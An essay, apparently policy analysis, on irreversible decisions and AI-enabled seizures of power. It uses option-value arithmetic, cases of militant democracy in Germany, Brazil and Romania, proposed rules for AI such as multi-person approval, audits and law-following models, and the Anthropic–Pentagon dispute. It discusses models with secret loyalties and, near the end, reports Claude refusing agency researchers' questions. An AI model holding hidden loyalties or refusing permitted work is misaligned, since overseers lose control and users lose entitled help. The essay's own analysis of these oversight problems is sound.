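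The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in 1994. Suppose a factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for 200 today, and from next year its price will be either 300 or 100 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an expected profit of 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected 773 in today's money. Building now gives up the chance to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the factory's cost. Bernanke's rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) is to invest once deferring the project costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

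### Giving one leader command of an automated army

Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to give one leader sole command of an automated army. If she is trustworthy, the arrangement brings a benefit of 15 in each of two periods, perhaps because the army can respond faster. If she isn't, she makes herself irremovable, which causes a permanent loss of 200. The legislators think there is a 90% chance that she is trustworthy. These numbers are invented.

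Granting her command now is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 7, so the legislators should agree if they have to decide now or never. But suppose they can wait one period, find out whether she is trustworthy, and grant command only if she is. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. The legislators give up an expected benefit of 13.5 in the first period but avoid an expected loss of 20, so waiting is better by 6.5.

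Waiting loses its advantage if they learn nothing from it. They would face the same 10% risk with only one period of benefits left, so granting command would be worth 13.5 − 20 = −6.5. They would refuse and end up with 0, instead of the 7 they could have had by agreeing at the start. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce people's ignorance.

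| Chance that she is trustworthy | Loss if she is not | Value of granting now | Value of waiting and learning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | −16 | 12 | Wait |
| 90% | 200 | 7 | 13.5 | Wait |
| 95% | 200 | 18.5 | 14.3 | Grant now |
| 90% | 100 | 17 | 13.5 | Grant now |
| 99% | 1,000 | 19.7 | 14.9 | Grant now |
| 99% | 2,000 | 9.7 | 14.9 | Wait |

If *p* is the chance that she is trustworthy and *L* is the loss if she is not, the grant passes a now-or-never test when *p* > *L*/(*L* + 30). Granting now beats waiting only when *p* > *L*/(*L* + 15). With a loss of 200, these thresholds are about 87% and 93%, and between them the grant passes the now-or-never test even though waiting is better. Waiting is therefore the better choice at 90% and granting now is better at 95%, but few people could judge a politician's character precisely enough to tell the two apart.

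Economists have defined option value in two ways that are easy to confuse. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that the forest and factory models can give different numbers, although Fisher argued that they measure the same thing. In the army example, learning is worth 13.5 to legislators who have already decided to wait, while being allowed to wait is worth 6.5 more than a now-or-never choice. The 7 from granting now should be compared with the 13.5, which favors waiting. A legislator who compared it with the 6.5 would wrongly conclude that it was time to act.

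The weakest part of the example is the assumption that one period will reveal her character. An untrustworthy leader has good reason to behave well while the legislature is watching. If she has a probability *m* of fooling it, waiting is worth 13.5 − 20*m*, which is more than 7 only when *m* is below about a third. Legislators may learn more about the machines than about her while they wait. A year of testing could show whether engineers can detect a secret loyalty, or whether the army can respond quickly under divided command.

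The mathematics also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. When a government can decide how much authority to hand over, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour handing over less. Option value may also be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests which found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The size of the loss is likely to matter just as much in decisions about political power.

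### The case for extra caution

A loss of 200 could represent 10 a year for twenty years. If the annual loss continued for a thousand years instead, the total would be 10,000, and the legislators would need to be about 99.85% sure of the leader before granting her command at once. If they discounted future losses by 3% a year, even an endless loss of 10 a year would come to only about 333, and being 96% sure would be enough. Much of the case for extra caution therefore depends on whether harm to people in the distant future counts for less than harm today.

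The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill think harm should not count for less merely because it comes later. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. A worldwide despotism that nobody could ever remove might qualify even if it killed no one. Bostrom also argues that because people are unsure what they should ultimately value, they have a reason to preserve their ability to notice mistakes and change course.

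In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level, then spend a long time working out what future it wants before doing anything irrevocable. He calls this second period the long reflection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill recommends keeping options open and possibly delaying events that could lock in one set of values, such as the formation of a world government.

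Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, people who care about the long term should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that this makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. They think people can also affect the long term by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. On their view, a permanent oligarchy that kept everyone comfortable could be well worth preventing even if it was not an existential catastrophe.

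Governments cannot postpone every irreversible decision, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. A country that already has a decisive lead has much less reason to share. Hard-to-reverse decisions may also come in quick succession, and any that a government postpones will compete with later ones for its attention. If the events of the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course.

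### When waiting is also irreversible

The precautionary principle applies similar caution to public policy. Under the version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This can mean acting before more is known, whereas the legislators in the example should wait until they have learned more. If power is already becoming concentrated through many small steps, doing nothing may make that concentration irreversible.

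The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts part of this reasoning. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. But he objects to precaution as a general rule because, in most choices, every option carries risks. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that a government trying to guard against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting.

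Both options in a choice can also lead to irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that cutting greenhouse gas emissions means spending capital that nobody can recover, and may mean relying more on nuclear power, which has lasting dangers of its own. He nevertheless concludes that the permanent losses from climate change justify spending more on emissions cuts. On his view, governments must therefore compare the permanent losses on each side, and the comparison will sometimes favour precaution.

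Rivalry between countries is the most serious version of this problem for AI. Suppose that waiting gives a hostile neighbour a chance *r* of gaining an unbeatable lead, which would also mean a loss of 200 and wipe out the benefits of the automated army. Waiting is then worth 13.5(1 − *r*) − 200*r*. If granting command now would remove the threat, it is the better choice for the legislators once *r* is above about 3%. A government that wants sole command for other reasons can easily claim that the danger is at least that high.

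But a threat from abroad is mainly a reason to build the army, and the legislators could do that without giving one person sole command. If two officials had to approve the army's major orders, the country might lose minutes in a crisis rather than a whole period. Exercises could help answer the narrower question of whether that delay would be acceptable. Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* makes a similar reply to critics of environmental precaution. If saving energy would remove the need for some offshore oil wells, not drilling them may pose no comparable danger.

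Preserving the status quo also favours whoever benefits from it. People who live under a dictatorship gain little from a general rule against large, irreversible political changes, because overthrowing the dictator would be such a change. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* assesses reversibility by whether an effect would fade by itself and whether people could undo it. By that standard, a revolution that sets up competitive elections closes fewer options than the dictatorship it replaces.

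### Very small chances of vast losses

If a permanent loss is large enough, almost any doubt about the leader rules out granting her command. Suppose the loss is a billion instead of 200. Waiting is then better than granting her command now unless the chance that she is untrustworthy is below about 15 in a billion. Nobody can estimate a chance that small, yet the decision depends on it. A legislator who put it at one in a hundred million would grant her command, while a colleague who put it at one in ten million would refuse.

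The same reasoning can support opposite policies. Someone could also claim a one-in-ten-million chance that refusing would let a foreign tyrant rule the world forever. The decision would then depend entirely on which of the two guesses is slightly larger.

Sunstein notes that governments reasonably spend large sums to reduce a small chance of disaster, as they do against terrorism. In that case, there is evidence about how terrorists operate and what stops them. Seizures of power also have a historical record, since dozens of elected leaders have attempted self-coups, so the chance that a leader would misuse an automated army is not vanishingly small. The chance that the leader's rule would then last for millions of years is far more speculative, and a policy that makes sense only because of that possibility has a weak basis. In the example, a 10% risk and a loss of 200 are enough to justify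 waiting, even without that possibility.

These numbers also cannot measure every kind of loss. Sunstein distinguishes option value from another meaning of irreversible harm, the loss of something unique that people do not value in the way they value money. His examples include the extinction of tigers or elephants, but many people would say the same of a nation's ability to govern itself. They could accept the arithmetic of the example and still deny that 15 units of military efficiency and 200 units of lost freedom can be compared on one scale.

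### Precautions that outlast the danger

To postpone irreversible choices, somebody must prevent everyone else from making them. During Ord's long reflection, this could mean spending a very long time stopping any country or company from building a decisive military lead. An authority strong enough to do that might itself be impossible to remove.

Bostrom considers the possibility that some future technology would devastate civilisation unless governments had far greater powers of surveillance and could act together worldwide. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that the risk of totalitarianism makes this remedy too dangerous. A reader replied that Bostrom presents the danger as one reason for such powers, not a conclusive case, and discusses their drawbacks himself. The essayist accepted the correction but still disagreed. Both sides recognise that surveillance could be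 used for permanent oppression, but they disagree about whether it would prevent more danger than it created.

Smaller precautions carry the same risk. A government might try to prevent a takeover by banning a party or by giving a security agency access to every large data centre. A later government that wanted to entrench itself could inherit these powers, as it could other emergency powers.

One response is to give such powers an expiry date. Legislators must then vote again to keep the powers, but they may choose to renew them. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

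Expiry dates can also make it safer to grant power. Suppose the leader's command lapses after one period unless the legislature renews it. If she proves untrustworthy and the command lapses, the loss is only 20. If she keeps the army anyway, the loss is still 200. If the lapse works against an untrustworthy leader with probability *e*, the temporary grant is worth 7 + 18*e*. When *e* is 90%, the grant is worth 23.2, much more than waiting, but when *e* is 10%, it is worth only 8.8, less than waiting. The temporary grant beats waiting when *e* is above about 36%.

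An expiry date in a statute would probably not reach that level, because the leader would command the forces she needed to ignore it. The army's systems would have to stop accepting her orders unless the legislature renewed her authority, and this would have to be a setting that neither she nor her appointees could change. Legislators would also need independent engineers to test it before they granted her the authority.

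Another approach is to choose precautions that a later majority can easily repeal. Sunstein describes judges who decide only the case in front of them as buying an option, since they remain free to rule differently later but leave others uncertain in the meantime. A legislature could similarly pass a two-year ban on sole command of automated forces. If the ban proved a mistake, the legislature could lift it with one vote, though the military would have lost some efficiency while it lasted. A new agency with its own armed units and secret files would be much harder to abolish, even if it began with the same purpose.

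## Defending democracy before a would-be ruler can entrench

A democracy can also act against a particular party or politician who seems likely to entrench themselves. This approach, called militant democracy, means legally restricting those who would use democratic freedoms to abolish democracy. Such restrictions work best early, but at that point there is little proof of what the target would do with power. Most rules proposed to prevent AI-enabled seizures of power avoid part of this difficulty because they bind every officeholder, so nobody has to prove one person's intentions.

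### Loewenstein's case for militancy

In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, described fascism as a technique for taking power, with no real ideology behind it. Fascist parties, he wrote, used free speech and seats in parliament to make democratic government unworkable, while building private armies that they claimed were for self-protection. The German government banned political uniforms in 1932 but lifted the ban within two months. He argued that states usually react too late, and by then fear of civil war paralyses them.

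Loewenstein wanted laws that would disable each part of the fascist technique, even if they violated fundamental rights. His *Militant Democracy II* lists fourteen kinds, including bans on subversive parties and private militias, limits on officials' political activity, and a special political police. He thought the right time to pass them was shortly after Hitler took power. Countries that waited found it harder to suppress movements that were already established.

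His evidence that such laws worked was weak. By his own account, fascists in Sweden, Norway and Denmark were too few to matter much anyway. Czechoslovakia had the toughest laws, yet its banned Nazi party returned under a new name and won 44 seats in 1935.

Estonia is a more serious problem for Loewenstein's case. In March 1934 its head of government, Konstantin Päts, declared an emergency and arrested the leaders of a far-right veterans' movement that expected to win the coming elections. Päts then postponed the elections and ruled as an autocrat until the Soviet occupation of 1940. Loewenstein cited Estonia's constitutional reform as one way to reach what he called "disciplined", or even "authoritarian", democracy.

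### Protecting only the ability to correct mistakes

The Dutch jurist George van den Bergh offered a narrower justification in 1936. A democratic people can revoke its decisions when they turn out badly, but it cannot peacefully revoke a decision to abolish democracy, so a democracy may bar that one decision. Popper's later test of democracy rests on the same idea. *Weerbare democratie* (Rijpkema, 2015) develops van den Bergh's justification into a full theory.

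Rijpkema argues that self-correction requires regular free elections, competition between parties and free speech, and that a party becomes a legitimate target only if it threatens one of these. A party that wants to nationalise every bank would be safe, because a later majority could sell the banks again, but a party that wants to abolish elections would not be. Rijpkema rejects the broader requirement that parties endorse a list of democratic values before competing, because governments could abuse it more easily.

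Alexander Kirshner's *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) gives more weight to the rights of the people a state would exclude. Kirshner argues that antidemocrats keep a claim to take part in politics, so the state may restrict them only to stop them from violating other people's political rights. Even a justified restriction makes the country less democratic, and whoever imposes it must answer for that harm. Rijpkema accepts that bans do such harm and would delay a ban until the danger outweighs it.

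Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman object in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017) that before a democracy can exclude its enemies, somebody must decide who they are. A vote cannot authorise that decision, because holding the vote already assumes who is entitled to take part. Philosophy News' *Democratic Self-Defense* describes the objection as one of inherent arbitrariness. Giving the decision to judges does not solve the problem, because the excluded citizens did not choose the judges.

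Hans Kelsen, whose reasoning Pakistan's judges later used to accept a coup, rejected such measures. *Democratic equality and militant democracy* cites him for the view that these measures violate political equality. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), he wrote in 1932 that democrats must stay faithful to their principles even when democracy is failing.

Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's objection is strongest against bans based on predictions. It is weaker when a court convicts someone of sending troops into parliament, because the judges are ruling on an act that would be a crime whoever committed it. But a state that waits for such an act may have no court left to try it. Rijpkema's narrow test makes bans less arbitrary, but some arbitrariness remains because judges must still predict what a party would do in office.

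### Germany's test for banning a party

In January 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a small neo-Nazi party. Under the court's test, set out in *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), a party can be banned only if it aims to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", meaning human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It must also work towards this systematically, with specific and weighty indications that it could succeed.

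The NPD failed only the last part. It had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and no other party in the federal or state parliaments would work with it. By declining to ban the NPD for this reason, the court abandoned its position of 1956, when it banned the Communist Party and held that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, calls the change a clear departure. Parliament then amended the constitution so that the court could cut off public money to such parties without proof that they might succeed. In 2024 the court did this to the NPD's successor for six years.

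Alternative for Germany (AfD) is electorally strong. Știrile ProTV's *Instanța din Bavaria a decis că AfD poate fi supravegheată* put its national support at about 29% in June 2026, nine points ahead of the chancellor's party. In September it won nearly 44% of the vote in the state of Saxony-Anhalt and 39 of the 83 seats. Its candidate for state premier, Ulrich Siegmund, needs 42 votes to win in either of the first two rounds of the election scheduled for 8 December, according to dpa-AFX's *AfD reicht Wahlvorschlag für Siegmund offiziell ein* (2026). In a third round, a simple majority of the votes cast would be enough.

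The legal dispute is about the AfD's aims. In May 2025 the federal domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as extremist. In February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne suspended that label until it decides the main case. According to news.at's *Gutachten*, the judges were sufficiently certain that some people within the AfD were working against the democratic order, but not that this characterised the party as a whole. The main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung.

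The Society for Civil Rights, a campaigning legal group, reached the opposite conclusion in June and expects an application to ban the AfD to succeed (Towfigh Nia, 2026, *German legal opinion says far-right AfD party is unconstitutional*). Eight people spent 13 months on its 1,500-page analysis. The evidence includes the party's plans to downgrade the rights of Muslims and of Germans with a migration background, and the fact that no faction publicly opposes the party's radicals any more.

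Only the federal government or either house of parliament can apply for a ban on the AfD, and in early December 2026 none had. Knauth (2026) reports in *Hamburg* that the federal and state interior ministers ended their meeting on 4 December without a joint decision. Thuringia's minister, Georg Maier, told Deutschlandfunk (*Verpflichtung aus der Verfassung*, 2026) that the constitution obliges the state to apply even if it is not certain to win. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, wants to defeat the AfD by governing well. Other politicians have proposed banning only the party's branches in four states, which analysts quoted by Kommersant expect to take at least two years.

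The NPD case took just over three years from application to judgment. At that pace, an application filed early in 2027 would lead to a ruling in 2030, after the next federal election. Even a two-year case would not end until 2029, the election year.

The strongest criticism of the German test is that the court may not ban a party until it is strong enough to have a chance of success, and by then a ban could deprive more than a quarter of voters of the party they chose. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) call a ban the sharpest weapon a democracy has against organised enemies, "albeit a double-edged one".

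German politicians have prepared for an AfD minister without needing a ruling on the party. The interior ministers can now act when 13 of the 16 states agree; previously, one state could block a decision. The Bundestag has also passed a bill that would let the federal government limit intelligence sharing with a state if it endangers vital security interests. dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) describes both changes. These measures protect much less than a ban would, but people can still vote for the AfD.

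The effect of a ban is also uncertain. Rijpkema cites research finding that the parties that replaced Refah in Turkey and Vlaams Blok in Belgium after court cases were less anti-democratic. Later events in Turkey weaken that example. The Constitutional Court banned Refah in 1998, and former members, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a more moderate party that won power in 2002. In 2008 the court came one vote short of banning that party too, and Erdoğan later consolidated power.

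### Disqualifying and prosecuting Bolsonaro

After Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidency in October 2022, the country's electoral court voted five to two to bar him from running for office until 2030. In July 2022 he had summoned foreign ambassadors and told them on state television, without evidence, that Brazil's voting system was unreliable. Brazilian law disqualifies a candidate for eight years for abusing political power or the media, if the abuse was serious enough to damage an election's legitimacy. Prosecutors need not show that it changed the result.

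Bolsonaro's criminal trial relied on a law he had signed in 2021, which punishes any attempt to overthrow the government or abolish democratic rule by violence or serious threat. The law has to cover attempts because a successful coup would leave nobody to prosecute it. The evidence included testimony from an aide who had made a plea deal, and from the army and air force commanders, who said Bolsonaro had discussed with them a draft decree to overturn the election. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted him by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months.

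He began serving the sentence that November and soon named his son Flávio as his candidate for the 2026 election. His supporters could therefore still vote for his movement. In December 2025 Congress passed a bill to shorten such sentences, but President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva vetoed it the following month.

Critics object most strongly that Justice Alexandre de Moraes supervised the investigation and then sat in judgment, although prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill him. If threatened judges had to step aside, defendants could remove any judge by threatening him. Still, a panel without Moraes would have made the verdict easier to defend. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, argued that the court lacked jurisdiction and that prosecutors had not proved an attempted coup.

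The Brazilian courts were judging what Bolsonaro had already done, so they had much better proof than a German court would have about the AfD's future conduct. But the courts did not stop his plot, which failed largely because the army and air force commanders would not join it.

### Annulling Romania's election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had trailed far behind in most polls, led the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Four days later, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round, it annulled the whole election.

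Romania's election law allows annulment for fraud that changes which candidates reach the second round, if someone requests it within three days of the vote. The court instead acted on its own initiative, under its general constitutional duty to see that presidential elections follow the rules. Its main evidence came from intelligence reports the president had declassified on 4 December. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and undisclosed payments to people promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending.

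The authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election, and in May 2025 the centrist Nicușor Dan beat another nationalist, George Simion, by about 54% to 46%. The annulment also kept President Klaus Iohannis in office past the end of his term, until he resigned in February 2025 under threat of suspension.

The published evidence showed a covert campaign but did not establish who ran it or how many votes it changed. Romanian journalists later reported that a governing party had paid for part of the TikTok activity. The Venice Commission advised in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, and should state precisely which violations could have affected the result. By that standard, the court's reasoning was too thin to justify annulling the election. But if the court had waited for better proof, Georgescu might have become president, with command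 of the armed forces, before investigators finished.

### Early action lacks proof and late action lacks power

Rijpkema thinks it is too early to ban a party when it has only just formed, and too late when the vote count already shows it winning a majority, as in Algeria in January 1992. The army there cancelled the election to stop an Islamist victory, and a civil war followed.

Suppose action against a would-be ruler succeeds only if a court has enough proof and officials will still enforce its ruling. The figures are invented. The last two columns show what happens if AI speeds up consolidation.

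| Year | Court has enough proof | Officials still enforce | Chance of success | Officials still enforce, with AI | Chance of success, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 80% | 8% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 90% | 20% | 18% | 5% | 4.5% |

If consolidation proceeds at the ordinary pace, year 3 is clearly the best time to act. If AI speeds it up, no year is good, because officials stop enforcing rulings before proof is available. Better early evidence would help more than faster rulings. If audits or protected whistleblowers raised the chance of having proof in year 1 to 40%, the chance of success that year would be 38% at the ordinary pace and 32% with AI.

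Gradual erosion makes proof even harder, because the people responsible may never announce an anti-democratic aim. Ginsburg and Huq (2018) warn in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* that older defensive techniques may fail against it. Fidesz was an established party when it won in 2010, and a court applying Germany's test would have had little reason to ban it. Once a party is in government, it also controls many of the tools meant to stop it.

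### Rules for AI that bind everyone

A legislature can require two signatures for a dangerous order without deciding whether the current president is an enemy of democracy. Such a rule excludes nobody from politics, so Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's objection hardly applies. The rule can also take effect before anyone has misused the technology.

| Proposed rule | Status in December 2026 | How an incumbent could remove it |
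|---|---|---|
| AI systems put the law above a leader's orders | Voluntary company policies; no general legal duty | Order a different model, or have this one retrained |
| Several people approve grave actions | In force for handling US nuclear weapons; a proposal for AI forces | Change the directive, or appoint compliant approvers |
| Government buys from independent suppliers | Partly in force as US purchasing guidance | Rescind the guidance, or claim urgency |
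| Legislatures, courts and auditors get equally strong AI | Mostly a proposal | Classify the systems as secret |
| Outsiders audit AI companies | Partly in force in the EU; otherwise mostly voluntary | Withdraw cooperation, or choose a friendly auditor |

Davidson and colleagues recommend versions of all five. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when instructed to, particularly if the agents work for a government. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models comes closest in practice, since it tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But the company can rewrite the constitution, which also does not fully cover models built for specialised uses, and these could include military systems.

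How well requiring several approvals prevents illegal orders depends heavily on who chooses the approvers. Suppose each official has a 30% chance of approving an illegal order and a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency. If any three of five officials must approve, an illegal order passes 16% of the time and a lawful one 99% of the time. If four must approve, those figures fall to 3% and 92%. But if the president appoints all five and each has a 90% chance of approving an illegal order, it passes 99% of the time under the three-of-five rule. The legislature and the courts should therefore choose some of the approvers.

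American practice falls well short of this. Two people must be present when anyone handles a nuclear weapon, but the president alone can order its use. A Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but it doesn't require several people to approve an attack, and the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

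When a government uses independent AI suppliers, a secret loyalty in one company's model is less dangerous because it would not affect every ministry. Suppliers can also refuse government demands. In February 2026, the Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic after the company would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such a refusal makes the dispute public, even if another supplier then steps in.

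Shared access would let a parliament's staff check the executive's plans with AI as strong as the executive's. But sharing access conflicts with the safety argument for restricting dangerous models to a few users. Letting legislators and judges use the models under supervision, without being able to copy them, would reduce that conflict. A government that runs the access scheme could still deny its critics access.

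The EU's AI Act gives outside audits their firmest legal basis. Companies that make the most capable general models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model. No single national government can repeal these duties. However, the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where a seizure of power would be most dangerous. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not require an outside audit.

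The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at six technology companies. The Associated Press described it as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. President Trump said he would name the person to oversee it. This arrangement might help restrain a company's chief executive, but it offers little protection against a president who wants the companies' help.

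Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company that month to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a laboratory, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Evaluators who see training as it happens are more likely to find a secret loyalty than auditors who receive a finished model. But they still depend on the company for access, and their findings protect the public only if they may publish them or take them to a regulator without the company's permission.

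A determined incumbent with a loyal majority could remove nearly all of these rules. They would be hardest to remove where that requires the cooperation of people the incumbent does not control, such as a foreign regulator or court-appointed approvers. The approval requirement would also be harder to remove if it were built into the automated units before delivery, so that changing it required engineers from several companies. A legislature could require this as a condition of funding the units, while it still decides whether to buy them.

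## Signs that the window is closing

A legislature can attach conditions to an automated army only while it can still refuse to pay for one. To judge how long that will last, legislators need signs that power is becoming harder to take back. These are different from signs that power is concentrating. A party that wins 70% of the seats has concentrated power, but voters can remove it at the next election. A president who replaces the officers most likely to refuse an illegal order becomes much harder to remove, even if she gains no new legal authority.

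Stead and Hobbs also separate acquiring power from entrenching it, and some of their figures measure only acquisition. Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. These shares show that a few companies hold a lot of power, but not whether a regulator or a competitor could still reduce it. Fidesz held concentrated power in Hungary for sixteen years, yet voters could still remove it.

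### Ten signs and how each could mislead

Few signs of entrenchment have published measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far freely downloadable AI models lag behind the best proprietary ones. Evidence about audit access comes mostly from individual cases, such as the one reported in IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). In that case, a federal judge ordered the Pentagon on 23 November to preserve the records of Project Meridian, an advisory panel on military technology. Three watchdog groups are suing because they believe the panel breaks the law on public meetings and records.

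| Sign | Route it concerns | How to measure it | Latest value | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government defies court orders | Courts | Share of orders that officials have not carried out by the deadline | No agreed figure | Officials may obey minor orders and evade the important ones |
| The government postpones elections | Elections | Days past the legal date | No agreed figure | War can justify a delay, and an unfair election can be on time |
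| Purges remove people who can refuse orders | Refusal by soldiers and officials | Dismissals of commanders, judges and military lawyers, compared with normal turnover | No regular count | Some dismissals are justified, and they stop once a purge is complete |
| Weapons fire without human approval | Refusal by soldiers | Share of armed units that need no human decision to fire | No public count | A person may approve every target within seconds |
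| Software makes official decisions without human approval | Refusal by officials | Share of arrests, dismissals and payments that no official reviews | No public count | Officials may sign whatever the software recommends |
| AI systems answer to one office | Elite revolt and refusal | Number of separately appointed people needed to change the systems' instructions | No public count | One person may control the others informally, or the systems may have a secret loyalty |
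| Developers use much better AI than they release | Any route on which opponents need comparable AI | Months between internal use and public release | No regular figure | Developers may hold a model back for safety |
| Open models fall behind closed ones | Any route on which opponents need comparable AI | Months of lag on the same tests | Four months overall and six to seven in cyber, according to Epoch AI | Opponents may have a good model but too few chips to run it |
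| Auditors and whistleblowers lose access | Courts and legislatures | Refused inspections, and dismissals of people who complained | Individual cases only | A fall in complaints may mean fewer abuses or more fear |
| The government punishes suppliers that refuse | Refusal by companies | Number of suppliers it excludes after they refuse a use | One prominent American case, involving Anthropic | Governments also drop suppliers for ordinary reasons |

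The worst gaps in the data concern automated force, automated administration and AI controlled by a single office. Any of these three developments could block several ways of undoing a concentration of power at the same time. A legislature could ask for the missing information whenever it votes on a defence budget, including how many armed units can fire without a human decision and who can change their instructions.

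### How far public AI lags behind

A ruler's opponents can partly keep up with her by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated a lag of around three months, which is too close to the newer figure to establish a trend.

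The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's index understated the lag as much, a four-month lag would be nearly eight months. But the comparison may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions can perform worse than the originals.

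Epoch's estimate also leaves out models that developers use internally but have not released. Anthropic's progress looked faster when METR counted unreleased models, which suggests that this omission matters.

Developers may also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI has a good safety reason for this, but the restriction also leaves any parliament outside the group less able to find flaws in its own systems.

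A four-month lag matters more the faster a ruler can consolidate power. Her opponents can catch up with the AI she started with if she needs eighteen months, but not if she needs three.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is about whether a company can refuse a government that wants its AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The restrictions were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical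 means of enforcing them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI can combine scattered records, which the government may lawfully buy without a warrant, into a complete picture of anyone's life. The department replied that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose.

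On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

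The courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted that overly constrained AI might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

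The appeals court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would violate its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had considered what appears to be the same refusal, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

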